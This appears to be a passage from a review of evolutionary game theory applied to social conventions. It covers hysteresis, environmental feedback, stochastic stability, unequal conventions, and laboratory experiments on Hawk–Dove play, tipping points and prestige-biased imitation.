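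This failure to return is called hysteresis. Between a penalty of 4 and a benefit of 3, either custom can persist, so we can't predict which one a society has from the current payoffs alone. Two towns with identical economies could have different customs because one had a subsidy forty years ago.

A government that pays people to use A can stop once more than 43% of them do. If it stops earlier, they drift back to B. It could also combine a benefit of 2, which would achieve nothing alone, with persuading slightly more than 14% of people to switch for reasons other than the payment. Someone who judged the subsidy and the persuasion separately might conclude that neither works.

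### Polarisation that outlasts a recession

*Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* (Stewart, McCarty and Bryson, 2020) uses hysteresis to explain why hostility between groups may continue after its economic causes have gone. People in the model choose how often to deal with their own group and how often with outsiders. In the main example, a deal within the group always succeeds and brings 0.5, while a deal with an outsider brings 1 but succeeds only 60% of the time. Deals with outsiders bring more on average, but each person makes only five deals, and anyone whose total falls too low suffers a steep loss, like a family falling below the poverty line. As the economy declines, people need more from their deals to avoid that loss.

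A simplified version with a sharp poverty line shows why people become cautious. Five deals with one's own group bring 2.5 for certain. Five deals with outsiders bring 3 on average, but less than 2 about 9% of the time. A family that needs 2 to pay its rent may therefore avoid outsiders. A family that needs 3 cannot pay its rent by dealing only with its own group, but has a 68% chance of paying it by dealing with outsiders, so desperate people take risks again. Stewart and colleagues find the same reversal in very poor economies.

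If outsiders accept every offer, contact between the groups recovers with the economy. In a second version, the outsider must also be willing, which makes this a coordination game. When everyone else avoids outsiders, an offer to one is certain to fail however strong the economy is, so mutual avoidance is always stable. Openness can stop being stable in a decline, and no economic boom is then large enough to restore it, even though everyone would be better off with it. In the earlier example, by contrast, a large enough penalty on A would have brought B back.

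Rising inequality had the same effect in simulations where the average economy stayed constant. A tenth of the population was wealthy, and as conditions worsened for the rest, they began to avoid outsiders. The habit spread to everyone because people copied the successful regardless of group, and it remained after inequality had fallen.

Stewart and colleagues offer a correlation across American states as evidence. In the presidential election years of 2008, 2012 and 2016, supporters of the two main parties disliked each other more in states with a higher Gini coefficient. But race and education had effects at least as strong. More importantly, the correlation doesn't test hysteresis, since many models without it would also predict more hostility where inequality is higher. A proper test would need places where inequality rose and then fell.

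The model does give a good reason to act early. Stewart and colleagues recommend a social safety net to keep people from becoming so badly off that they start avoiding outsiders. Once avoidance is widespread, a safety net would come too late, and reversing it would require many people to change their behaviour together. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a war or another national crisis might cause such a change.

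### When behaviour changes its own payoffs

So far the payoffs have changed for reasons outside the game, but people's own choices often change them too. Parents who decline vaccination make outbreaks more likely, and an outbreak gives other parents a stronger reason to vaccinate. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) added this feedback to the replicator equation.

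Let x be the share of people who use a common resource with restraint, and let n be the state of the resource, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full). In their first example, restraint pays better when the resource is less than half full, and overuse pays better when it is more than half full. The resource recovers as long as more than a third of people show restraint:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,x(1-x)(1+x)(1-2n), \qquad \frac{dn}{dt}=n(1-n)(3x-1)$$

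A small ε means that the resource changes slowly compared with behaviour. Suppose the resource is nearly exhausted and few people show restraint. Restraint then does better than overuse, so it spreads, and the resource begins to recover. Once the resource is more than half full, overuse does better and spreads until the resource declines and the cycle starts again. At every value of n except one-half, the game has a single ESS. But the population never settles at it, because its own behaviour keeps changing which strategy is the ESS. An ESS analysis of the game on any one day would give the right direction of change but the wrong outcome.

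Hysteresis can drive these cycles too. In another example from Weitz and colleagues, universal restraint is stable while the resource level n is below 3/4, and universal overuse is stable while n is above 1/2. Between these levels both are stable, so people continue with whatever they are already doing. Restraint therefore lasts until the resource is well above the level at which overuse becomes stable, and overuse then lasts until much of the resource is gone. The swings grow over time, and the population stays near each extreme for longer each time before it switches.

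With different payoffs, the swings die out at an intermediate level. Weitz and colleagues found that this can happen only if restraint is the better choice in a depleted environment when everyone else is overusing it. If restraint is the better choice in a depleted environment only when others show it too, the resource ends up exhausted from almost any start. Even if nearly everyone begins with restraint, the resource recovers, people are tempted to overuse it, and then nobody is willing to be the first to stop.

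Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, extended this to resources that regrow by themselves, such as fish, and to pollutants that decay. They describe the possible outcomes using four incentives. Two are the gains from heavily exploiting a rich environment, either first ("leading a gold rush") or after everyone else has. The other two are the gains from being first or last to cut back in a poor environment.

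If people don't benefit from leading a switch in either direction, the population stays with heavy or light use, depending on where it started. If they benefit from leading in both directions, the population either settles into a stable mixture or cycles. Cycles occur only if the incentives to follow are stronger overall than the incentives to lead and the environment responds slowly. In one example, a mixture with about 58% light users is stable when the environment responds quickly. If the environment responds at less than about 0.065 times the speed at which strategies spread, people keep joining each trend long after it stops making sense, and the population cycles instead.

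This conflicts with the finding by Weitz and colleagues that speed does not affect whether cycles persist. Tilman and colleagues showed that the earlier finding holds only if the environment has no tendency of its own to regrow or decay. Fish stocks and pollutants do have such tendencies, so the later result is the better guide to them.

In the analysis, a simple fishery never cycles. Each boat gains the same from fishing harder whether or not other boats do so, and the result is a stable mixture of high and low effort. Letting the price of fish fall as the catch rises doesn't produce cycles either, because it affects every boat in the same way. Cycles appear when fishing methods become more efficient as more people use them and can learn from one another.

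Real societies face outside shocks and feedback together. Most models include only one of them, though *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks* combines both. Applying a model with fixed payoffs to a new technology assumes that people's use of the technology won't change what it is worth to them. That is reasonable if the technology only saves its user fuel, but not if it is a fishing net that depletes the lake's fish.

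### Different partners and rare accidents

A society can also leave an equilibrium when no payoff has changed, for example if people start meeting different partners. Skyrms explained in a 2007 lecture that cooperators can do better than defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they meet each other often enough. In the Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 20 and an injury of 18, everyone becomes a Hawk if people meet at random. Suppose instead that people meet their own type in a fraction r of encounters and a random person in the rest. Rare Doves among Hawks then average 10r, compared with 1 for the Hawks, so Doves can return once r is above 10%. Above about 53%, they replace the Hawks entirely. A new road or a new way of finding trading partners could therefore change the equilibria without changing what anyone gains or loses in an encounter.

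A population can also change through accidents. The ESS test covers recovery from one small disturbance, but real populations are disturbed all the time, and several accidents may happen together. Foster and Young's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990) introduced a stricter idea of stability that takes this into account. Roughly, a state is stochastically stable if a population continues to spend a substantial part of its time there as accidents become extremely rare.

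Suppose ten people play the coordination game without any private benefit. In each period, everyone makes the best choice given what people did in the last period, except that each person has a 5% chance of choosing the other option by mistake. Leaving B takes five simultaneous mistakes, and leaving A takes six.

| Chance of a mistake | Average wait to leave B | Average wait to leave A | Time spent at A |
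|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16,000 periods | 363,000 periods | 96% |
| 1% | 41 million periods | 4.9 billion periods | 99% |

Both customs are ESSs, but only A is stochastically stable. Stochastic stability gives theorists a way to choose between several ESSs without knowing where the population started, but the prediction may concern an extremely distant future. With 100 people and a 5% chance of a mistake, a population following B would take more than 10²⁸ periods on average to leave it.

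The wait for a custom to change is much shorter if people respond to a few neighbours instead of the whole population, because a few mistakes can then change the custom in one neighbourhood, and the new custom can spread from there. Even so, stochastic stability is of little use for predicting what will happen to a custom in the next fifty years unless someone has also estimated the wait.

### Refusing on purpose

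People who break with an unfair custom seldom do so by mistake. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, compared random mistakes with deliberate refusals, in which people deviate only toward arrangements that would benefit them if everyone adopted them. They give an example in which two groups of equal size can agree on one of three contracts, and people who ask for different contracts get nothing. From their payoffs, one can work out how many people have to deviate at the same time to upset each contract:

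| Contract (group 1 gets / group 2 gets) | Fewest deviators, if people deviate at random | Fewest deviators, if people deviate deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 60 | 12% of group 2 ask for 36 / 1 | 75% of group 1 ask for 12 / 20 |
| 12 / 20 | 25% of either group ask for the contract that is worst for them | 71% of group 2 ask for 5 / 60 |
| 36 / 1 | 2% of group 1 ask for 5 / 60 | 75% of group 2 ask for 12 / 20 |

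With random mistakes, the 12 / 20 contract is the hardest to upset, and it prevails in the long run. But the 5 / 60 contract fails for an odd reason: people getting 60 accidentally ask for a contract that would give them 1. When people deviate deliberately, the 5 / 60 contract prevails instead. The 36 / 1 contract is just as hard to leave as the 5 / 60 contract, but the population hardly ever reaches it, since at least 95% of group 1 would have to demand it together.

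So deliberate resistance doesn't necessarily favour equality. People who get 60 have so much to lose by giving in that it takes a very large share of the other group to make them do it. (The 5 / 60 contract also has the largest total, so it isn't simply a bad arrangement that survives.)

Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) show in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* that being numerous can make matters worse for the disadvantaged. Suppose poor and rich people get 10 each under an equal convention, and 4 and 14 under an unequal one. The rich give up the unequal convention if more than 14/24 (58%) of the poor refuse it at once, while the poor give up the equal one if more than 10/14 (71%) of the rich do the same. With 100 people in each group, that takes 59 poor people or 72 rich people, so the equal convention lasts longer. With 300 poor and 100 rich people, it takes 176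 poor people or 72 rich people, so the unequal convention lasts longer, even though it produces less in total. In this example, that happens once the poor outnumber the rich by more than about 1.22 to 1.

Large groups are at a disadvantage for the same reason that a hundred coins are less likely than ten to come up at least 70% heads. This depends on people deciding independently whether to refuse. If a union or a church can get its members to act together, the disadvantage disappears, and the group's size may become a strength. Hwang and colleagues accept that real acts of resistance are probably linked to some extent, and present their model as a benchmark for a society without any means of coordination.

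Experiments support the idea that people deviate in the direction they prefer. In an experiment by Lim and Neary, cited by Hwang and colleagues, participants departed from their best reply 2.25% of the time when it was also the option they preferred, and 20.85% of the time when it wasn't. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* reports a similar bias and finds that people deviate less when they stand to lose more by it. With both effects in the model, the long-run norm becomes the "Egalitarian" division, which makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. Of the three contracts above, 12 / 20 comes closest to it.

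Theorists changed only their assumptions about how people break the rules, and the predicted winner shifted from the moderate contract to the very unequal one and back toward the moderate one. A prediction of which custom will survive in the long run is therefore no more reliable than the evidence about how people break the rules.

### Agreements with enforcement

One example in Hwang and colleagues' paper is seating on buses in the segregated American South. A white passenger who respected the rule of first come, first served would have disrupted the custom as much as a black passenger who sat at the front. In the model, a black and a white passenger whose expectations don't match both get nothing. But segregation was also the law, and the police arrested people who broke it. Hwang and colleagues leave differences in the harm a mismatch does, including harm from violence or government penalties,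 to later work. The omission matters here because a black passenger risked arrest, a much greater harm than a delayed bus.

Vlerick uses the term "social contract" for any commonly understood rules of cooperation, from an unspoken duty to share meat after a hunt to a written law. Some of these rules maintain themselves, while others need enforcement. In *Conclusions*, Maynard Smith described game theory as optimisation extended to participants whose interests conflict. Enforcement changes what people can gain by acting on that conflict, but the conflict remains.

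In Hawk–Dove with a prize of 12 and an injury of 18, an agreement to be Doves would raise everyone's average from 2 to 6, but a promise alone won't keep people to it. Suppose a court imposes an average penalty of f per attack on the attacker. The stable share of Hawks is then (6 − f)/9. A penalty of 3 reduces that share from two-thirds to one-third but leaves the same pattern, a mix of Hawks and Doves. A penalty of more than 6 changes the pattern, and everyone becomes a Dove. If the court catches only half of all attackers, the fine has to be more than 12. People could each give up as much as 4 per encounter to maintain such a court and still be no worse off than without it.

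The court has to be permanent, however, because without it attacking becomes advantageous again and the population returns to two-thirds Hawks. In the coordination game, a law that penalised B by more than 3 would need to last only until 43% of people had switched to A. After that, each person would do better by choosing A even without the law.

A model with a court also has to explain why the judges and police do their jobs. This is the problem of who punishes those who fail to punish, which also arose in the village of 50. If taxes pay the police, the stability of peaceful behaviour depends on the stability of the tax system, which the Hawk–Dove model does not include.

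The existence of a law also does not prove that the law caused the behaviour. Bowles and Naidu (2008) write in *Persistent Institutions* that small elite groups negotiate and implement some institutional changes. In many other cases, large numbers of people informally adopt a new practice, such as a different division of the harvest between tenant and landlord, and formal rules confirm it later. A historian who dates one of these informal changes by its statute would put it too late and might credit the wrong people.

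### What has to come from outside the game

An ESS analysis starts from a list of strategies and a table of payoffs, both of which must come from outside the analysis. To predict the effect of a new technology, someone first has to work out how it changes the payoffs, which may be harder than the game theory. For example, a cheap and deadly weapon raises C, the harm from losing a fight, which reduces the share of Hawks. But it might also raise the attacker's chance of winning, which may increase that share. Nobody can calculate the net effect from V/C without measuring both effects, and the second requires a different model because Hawk–Dove assumes that two Hawks are equally likely to win.

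New technology may also add a strategy. Suppose A and B in the coordination game are technical standards and everyone uses B. Someone then invents a converter that works with both. It reduces its owner's payoff by 0.1 per encounter, and two people who both have one use A. If a share y of the population owns a converter, owners average 3 + y − 0.1, while everyone else still gets 3. Converters therefore spread once more than 10% of people have them. When everyone has one, a person can gain 0.1 by using A alone, so A takes over. Without the converter, 43% of people would have had to switch to A before it could spread. No existing payoff has changed, and nobody who studied only A and B could have predicted the result.

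An option to stay out of the game can have a similar effect. Shuvo and Kabir (2024), in *Investigating the impact of environmental feedback on the optional prisoner's dilemma*, added this option to a model with environmental feedback. The model produced coexistence, oscillations or chaos, depending on the strength of the feedback, and defection lost its usual advantage. A strategy that was proved stable can therefore lose its stability when people invent a new option.

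The analysis also treats the rules of the game as fixed, although people can sometimes change them. According to Skyrms, evolutionary analysis shows which social contracts are possible, but not what people should do about them. "We can try to change the social contract," he said.

Who can change an unequal convention depends on facts that aren't included in the payoffs, such as who can vote. In the society with 300 poor and 100 rich people, each poor person would gain 6 from replacing the unequal convention and each rich person would lose 4. If all 400 people could vote on a binding rule and voted in their own interests, the poor majority would choose equality. If only the rich could vote, they would keep the unequal convention, even though the strategies, payoffs and equilibria would be the same.

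## Laboratory experiments with groups of people

The payoffs in a model of a real society are usually guesses. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs and pay participants according to them. If the participants then behave differently from the prediction, it must be because of how they make choices or because they care about something besides the money.

### Hawks and Doves for money

Oprea and colleagues had students play Hawk–Dove with a prize of 12 points and an injury penalty of 18. They held eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. They added 3 points to every payoff, so two Hawks got 0 each, two Doves got 9 each, and a Hawk who met a Dove got 15 while the Dove got 3. The students saw the strategies labelled only as A and B.

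Each session had 20 periods of 120 seconds. Students could switch between A and B at any moment, and a screen showed them what they were earning and what their opponents were choosing. In ten of the periods, each student played against everyone else in the session. In the other ten, the computer split them into two groups, and each student played only against the other group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but the students never knew which one applied.

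| | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two groups: predicted | Two groups: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap in Hawk play between the groups** | 21 points, by chance | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| **Earnings as a share of the maximum** | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| **Gini coefficient** | 0 | Very low | 33.3% | 27.5% |

(The predicted Gini coefficient is below the 50% of the earlier model because of the extra 3 points.)

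When the students formed one population, the share of Hawks reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed close to it. They therefore lost almost half of their possible earnings, as the theory predicts. When the computer divided the same students into two groups, they moved toward an outcome in which one group played Hawk and the other played Dove. By the end of a period, about one member of the more aggressive group still played Dove, and one or two members of the other group still played Hawk.

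The lower group may have adjusted less completely because its members had less to lose by switching. Once the groups have fully separated, a member who switches loses 3 points in the lower group and 6 in the upper group.

The computer chose everyone's first move at random in each period, which allowed Oprea and colleagues to test how much the starting point matters. Sometimes it put one group above two-thirds Hawks and the other below. If the group with more Hawks was the same one as at the end of the previous period, it ended with more Hawks again about 90% of the time. If the order was reversed, each group was about equally likely to end with more Hawks. When both groups started on the same side of two-thirds, the old order usually returned, regardless of which group started with more Hawks. Under the replicator equation, the group that starts with more Hawks always ends with more. The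 results contradict this because the students remembered earlier periods, which the equation leaves out.

The students also seem to have held grudges. At the start of later periods with two groups, Hawk play rose sharply, though the payoffs didn't justify it, and then declined. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the students were pursuing vendettas, which they gave up as their losses grew.

The results bear on whether, in a population with two-thirds Hawks, each person switches between Hawk and Dove or some people mostly play Hawk while others mostly play Dove. Individual records suggest that many students specialised. In the single population, only about 60% of students were using the better-paying option at any moment, but the two options paid almost the same by then.

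### Why earlier experiments found less

Earlier experiments gave weaker results. As Oprea and colleagues report, Daniel Friedman's 1996 study included Hawk–Dove games of 10 to 16 rounds. With one population, the number of Hawks came within two players of the prediction in almost seven-eighths of cases, but within one player in less than a third. With two populations, only 14% of cases came within one player of the predicted split, while 81% stayed near equal shares of Hawks in both populations, a state that is unstable in theory. In 1995, John Van Huyck and colleagues tested a related game of up to 70 rounds and found no convergence with one population and only weak signs of it with two.

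Lack of time is a plausible reason why people in Friedman's game did not leave the equal state within the hour, even if the payoffs made that state unstable, as the theory says. Near the equal state, Hawk and Dove earn almost the same payoff, so people have little reason to switch and a small gap between the groups grows slowly at first. Students who can switch at any moment for two minutes also have many more chances to adjust than students who make 16 choices.

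### When one side has more to lose

In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq (2023) tested whether inequality between groups makes agreement easier. They recruited 216 participants in Bologna and divided them into sets of eight, each with four "red" and four "blue" players. In each round, a red player met a blue player, and both chose a number from 0, the most aggressive, to 10, the most yielding. Everyone played five series of 15 rounds, with new opponents in each series.

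In one version, both colours were equally strong. In another, red players were stronger, so any given pair of choices earned them more than in the equal version and earned blue players less. The main payoffs were:

| | Equal strength (red / blue) | Red stronger (red / blue) |
|---|---|---|
| **Both fight (0 and 0)** | 5 / 5 | 6 / 4 |
| **Red yields (10), blue fights (0)** | 24 / 76 | 35 / 65 |
| **Blue yields (10), red fights (0)** | 76 / 24 | 87 / 13 |
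| **Both yield (10 and 10)** | 50 / 50 | 57 / 43 |

By the end, pairs of equal strength reached an equilibrium only about 20% of the time. Pairs of unequal strength did so about 45% of the time, with the stronger player giving way. Red players yielded more in 98% of the series. The final Gini coefficient was 31.8% with unequal strength, lower than the 39.9% with equal strength.

The payoffs make this less surprising. If the other side fights, a strong player loses 29 points by fighting back instead of yielding, but a weak player loses only 9, so the weak had less to lose by holding out. The result is also more equal when the strong player yields than when the weak player does, so a dislike of inequality would lead people to the same outcome. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

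Before the first round, Blázquez de Paz and colleagues also asked players what they expected the other side to do. In the equal version, players who expected their opponents to yield tended to yield too, apparently to return a favour, although the best reply in Hawk–Dove is to do the opposite. This tendency may partly explain why the average choices of the equal groups differed by only 1.2 on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 5.0 when one side was stronger.

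The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?* summarises a study in which the first rounds of a coordination game strongly influenced the rest. Models that assumed random first moves fitted the results poorly, while models that used people's actual first tendencies did better. Predicting a custom from the size of its basin of attraction can therefore be unreliable, because that method also assumes random starting points.

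### How people imitate and explore

The replicator equation describes people who copy others in proportion to how much better those others are doing. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, checked this description against the choices of 400 people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2010, Arne Traulsen and colleagues had studied how people change strategies in such games.

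The players formed 25 groups of 16, and each group occupied a four-by-four grid on a computer. For 25 rounds, each player chose to cooperate or defect with all four neighbours at once, and then saw what the neighbours had done and earned. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, while in the other ten the computer moved everyone to a new place after each round.

In Nowak and May's grid models, fixed neighbours can protect cooperation because cooperators form clusters. Among real people, fixed neighbours made no significant difference. Cooperation fell over time whether neighbours were fixed or changing, and median earnings were €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with changing ones.

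About 75% of choices matched what the player's best-earning neighbour had just done, which was only slightly higher than chance. Grujić and colleagues estimated the chance rate by randomly reassigning the neighbours in the data 10,000 times. The rate was high because the best-earning neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying.

The changes of strategy are better evidence. People were more likely to switch when a neighbour using the other strategy had earned much more than they had. This is close to the kind of imitation from which the replicator equation can be derived.

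But people also switched when all four neighbours had done the same as they had, leaving no different move to copy. This exploration became less frequent over time but never rare. People's choices also depended on their own last move. Someone who had just cooperated was more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated, while someone who had just defected was less likely to start cooperating in the same situation. When Grujić and colleagues simulated players who followed these inferred rules, fixed neighbours again made no difference, even in much larger populations, because frequent exploration broke up the clusters of cooperators before they could protect anyone.

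Frequent exploration also matters for stability, because the ESS test covers only rare newcomers. In the earlier example of ten people in a coordination game, the group took an average of 16,000 periods to leave the worse custom when each person had a 5% chance of trying the other option. With a 20% chance, it would take about 30 periods. Exploration rates from a Prisoner's Dilemma may not apply to a custom where every deviation leaves a person worse off, since people experiment less when they lose more by it. But a modeller who assumes that people rarely experiment may greatly overestimate how long a custom will last.

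### How large a minority has to be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how many people must deliberately keep breaking with a convention to change what everyone else does.

The experimenters recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both partners typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if not. Participants saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

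In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less of the population, the new name failed, with an average of only 6% of the other members using it by the last round. In the five groups with 25% or more, a majority adopted it. Confederates who made up 25% to 27% of a group persuaded 72% to 100% of the others, and a minority of 31% persuaded all of them. In one pair of groups, one additional confederate was enough for the new name to succeed rather than fail.

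The two names were equally good, so in the simple coordination model a new name would need half the population. A committed minority can succeed with less because its members never switch back and the others have short memories. Suppose ordinary members remember their last 12 partners, use whichever name they met more often, and toss a coin if there is a tie. If confederates are a share C of the population, the total share using the new name, x, settles where

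$$x = C + (1-C)\,f(x)$$

Here f(x) is the chance that an ordinary member's recent experience favours the new name. With a minority of 20%, fewer than 2% of the others use the new name at any moment, because they rarely meet several partners in a row who prefer it. With 24%, about 7% do. Just above 24%, there are enough converts to produce more, and the only remaining solution is that everyone uses the new name.

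In simulations by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority had to reach 24.3% of a large population to overturn an established convention. The researchers based the simulated players' memory length on how participants behaved in the experiment, so the match between the simulations and the experimental results isn't an entirely independent test. Longer memories raise the required share, but it stays well below half.

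"Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention" warns against treating 25% as the universal share of committed people needed to change a convention. Earlier models had suggested 10%, and observers of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% or more. Nobody in the experiment was attached to the old name, and the confederates had no reason to give up when they failed to match their partners.

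### Stuck with the wrong colour

Outside an experiment, somebody has to volunteer to go first. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied when people do this. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each round, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then members began to earn more from green, one by one in random order, and everyone knew how fast this was happening.

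Two people who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for someone whose colour was rarer in the group. The first people to choose green therefore paid the most. If b is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and p is the largest possible penalty, a person who expects to have no influence on others should switch once the share choosing green reaches

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{b}{p}\right)$$

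People who think their own example will speed up the change should switch before the tipping threshold is reached. With a threshold of 43%, the model implies that someone would go first only if they expected to bring the change forward by more than six rounds. With a threshold of 30%, they would need to expect a gain of only one and a half rounds.

Andreoni and colleagues ran nine versions with six groups each:

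| Version | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early and lasting support of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
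| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

In the first four versions, the model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 groups. Andreoni and colleagues estimated people's expectations from the experiment itself, but the model still did well when they fitted it to some versions and tested it on others. It also correctly predicted every outcome in the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues.

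All six baseline groups were still using blue when nearly everybody would have been better off with green. Members had an accurate idea of what others wanted, because the rate of change was public, but they couldn't be sure when the others would act. A poll in round 14, when about three-quarters of members should have preferred green, gave them a moment to act together. It helped five of six groups change to green without changing the payoffs.

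The groups that set their own penalties are the most relevant to harmful customs. Members raised the penalty over time, especially after mismatches had cost them money, although lowering it would have made change easier. This spared them the losses of a transition but kept them in the worse norm. Boyd and Richerson had shown that punishment can stabilise almost any custom, but their model didn't explain why people would choose to enforce a custom that harms them. The experiment suggests one reason: people who have just lost money because of a nonconformist want fewer nonconformists.

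Instant information reduced the number of attempts to start a change, apparently because would-be leaders quickly saw that most people were still choosing blue. Rewards produced leaders in every group, but only half the groups followed them. With only six groups per version, these results are uncertain. If three of the 12 groups in two versions changed for reasons unrelated to the version, all three would be in one particular version about one time in 11.

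Most of those who tried to start a change would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing blue, even when the change succeeded. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming. A slow transition could reduce everyone's earnings. In the groups of ten, average earnings were especially low because the two colours coexisted for so long (Efferson, 2021, *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*). Moving to a better equilibrium can therefore leave people worse off overall if they don't have long to benefit from it.

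### Whom people choose to follow

The students in the Hawk–Dove experiments gained rank by fighting. People can also gain rank through prestige, which others grant freely to someone they think skilled or worth copying. In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) studied how unequal people's influence becomes when nobody is forced to follow anyone.

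They began with a model of 400 people who repeatedly choose someone to copy. Leaving aside distance, the chance of choosing a particular person is proportional to

$$(1+P)^{s}$$

where P is that person's prestige, based on how often others have copied them. The exponent s is the observers' sensitivity to prestige. If s is 1, influence grows in proportion to prestige. If it is higher, people who are already popular attract a disproportionate share of new followers. In the model, influence was fairly equal when s was low but became highly unequal above about 1.25. If distance didn't matter, everybody ended up following one person once s reached 1.5.

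Morgan and colleagues then measured s in an experiment with 800 online participants in groups of ten. The participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and had to say which colour was more common. The split was always 42 to 38. After ten rounds alone, they played 40 rounds in which they made a judgment and then had to choose a group member to copy. A table showed how often others had copied each member and how accurate that member had been in the last one, three, five or ten rounds. Participants earned more if they and the people they copied were right.

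Sensitivity to prestige was estimated at 2.76. At that value, someone who has been copied twice as often as another person is almost seven times as likely to be copied next. The average Gini coefficient of influence was 0.47, whereas it would have been only about 0.08 if ten people had copied one another at random for 40 rounds.

People relied on prestige most when they knew little about accuracy. When they could see only the last round, they gave prestige more than three times as much weight as accuracy. When they could see the last ten, they gave it less than half as much weight as accuracy. But prestige was least useful where people relied on it most. It was clearly related to skill in the three versions that showed people more rounds, but only weakly, if at all, in the version that showed only one, where several unskilled people became popular.

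Influence was about as unequal when people relied mainly on accuracy as when they relied on prestige. They were so sensitive to small differences in accuracy that the most accurate member of a group attracted nearly all the influence that came from accuracy. Prestige alone therefore can't explain the inequality measured by the Gini coefficient.

### From counting dots to ancient hierarchies

Morgan and colleagues also simulated the evolution of prestige sensitivity. In each generation, 2,000 individuals formed groups of 20 and chose whom to copy in 40 rounds. Those who copied more able individuals had more offspring, who inherited their parents' sensitivities with small mutations. After 5,000 generations, sensitivity to prestige had settled at around 3 and sensitivity to accuracy at around 20, compared with 2.76 and 22.35 among the participants. Morgan and colleagues conclude that prestige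 sensitivity is probably an evolved adaptation, and that hierarchies based on it are ancient.

The simulated individuals always gave prestige more weight than accuracy, whereas people gave accuracy more weight in three of the four versions of the experiment. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people have learned to be wary of prestige because in real life it can come from irrelevant things.

Even where the numbers agree, this doesn't show that genes are responsible. The participants earned money for copying accurate people, and in almost the same task, the simulated individuals had more offspring if they did so. People who had learned from school, work or the internet that popular sources are often good could have produced similar numbers. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare people who grew up in very different societies, or follow children as they learn.

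The task also required everyone to copy somebody, although they could choose themselves. Being popular brought no power over others and no extra pay. Only 501 of the 800 participants completed every round, but this is a smaller problem because people who completed at least half of the copying rounds made 94% of the choices in the analysis.

Real foragers can also resist the growth of prestige. Morgan and colleagues mention that the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa belittle the meat a successful hunter brings home. Among the Aché of Paraguay, hunters leave their kills outside the camp for others to find. Even if all humans share the psychology that Morgan and colleagues measured, the degree of inequality could vary widely with customs like these. Their results are good evidence that unequal influence can arise within 40 decisions without force or threats, but much weaker evidence about how people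 lived before farming.

### Which game a society is playing

All these experimenters knew the payoffs because they had chosen them. In these conditions, people often moved toward the predicted equilibrium, sometimes coming quite close to it. But such experiments cannot establish which game the people of a particular town or workplace are playing.

Wage bargaining illustrates the difficulty. *Beyond Hawks and Doves* (Bigoni, Blazquez De Paz and Le Coq, 2024), the published version of the experiment with red and blue players, treats it as a Hawk–Dove game in which the owner has more at stake. A strike stops production and may do lasting damage to the business, so the owner is more likely to give way. In the simulations by Popa-Wyatt and colleagues, the side with the higher income when bargaining fails usually gets the larger share. That could be the owner, who may have savings to live on while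 the strikers go unpaid. The two games would then predict opposite winners, and people in a laboratory might well behave as predicted in both. To choose between the games, a researcher would need to know how long the firm and the workers could each survive a strike.

The same problem arises with conventions. Efferson gives the example of Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right one morning in September 1967. The change worked quickly because drivers cared only about driving on the same side as everyone else. He contrasts this with face masks in a pandemic, which some people may refuse to wear because their opponents wear them. If one group adopts the custom, the other has more reason to reject it, and there may be no tipping point. The kind of campaign that succeeded in the naming experiment could make such a division worse.

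Even in a suitable case, anyone using the threshold formula outside the laboratory has to estimate the penalty for nonconformity. Families who have never broken a custom may not know how severe the penalty would be. As the students who set their own penalties showed, people may also raise the penalty once others begin to break the custom, so an estimate made before a campaign could be too low after the campaign starts.

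## Wealth inequality in small-scale and ancient societies

In the prestige experiment, unequal influence appeared within 40 decisions and ended with the session, but real hierarchies can last for centuries. Smith and colleagues distinguish achieved inequality from institutionalised inequality. Achieved inequality comes from a person's own strength, skill or age and fades when those do, as when a hunter loses standing because his eyesight is failing. Institutionalised inequality comes from inheritance or some other fixed rule, so an aristocrat with failing eyesight keeps his standing. Most anthropologists and archaeologists think that institutionalised inequality was absent for most of our species' roughly 300,000 years.

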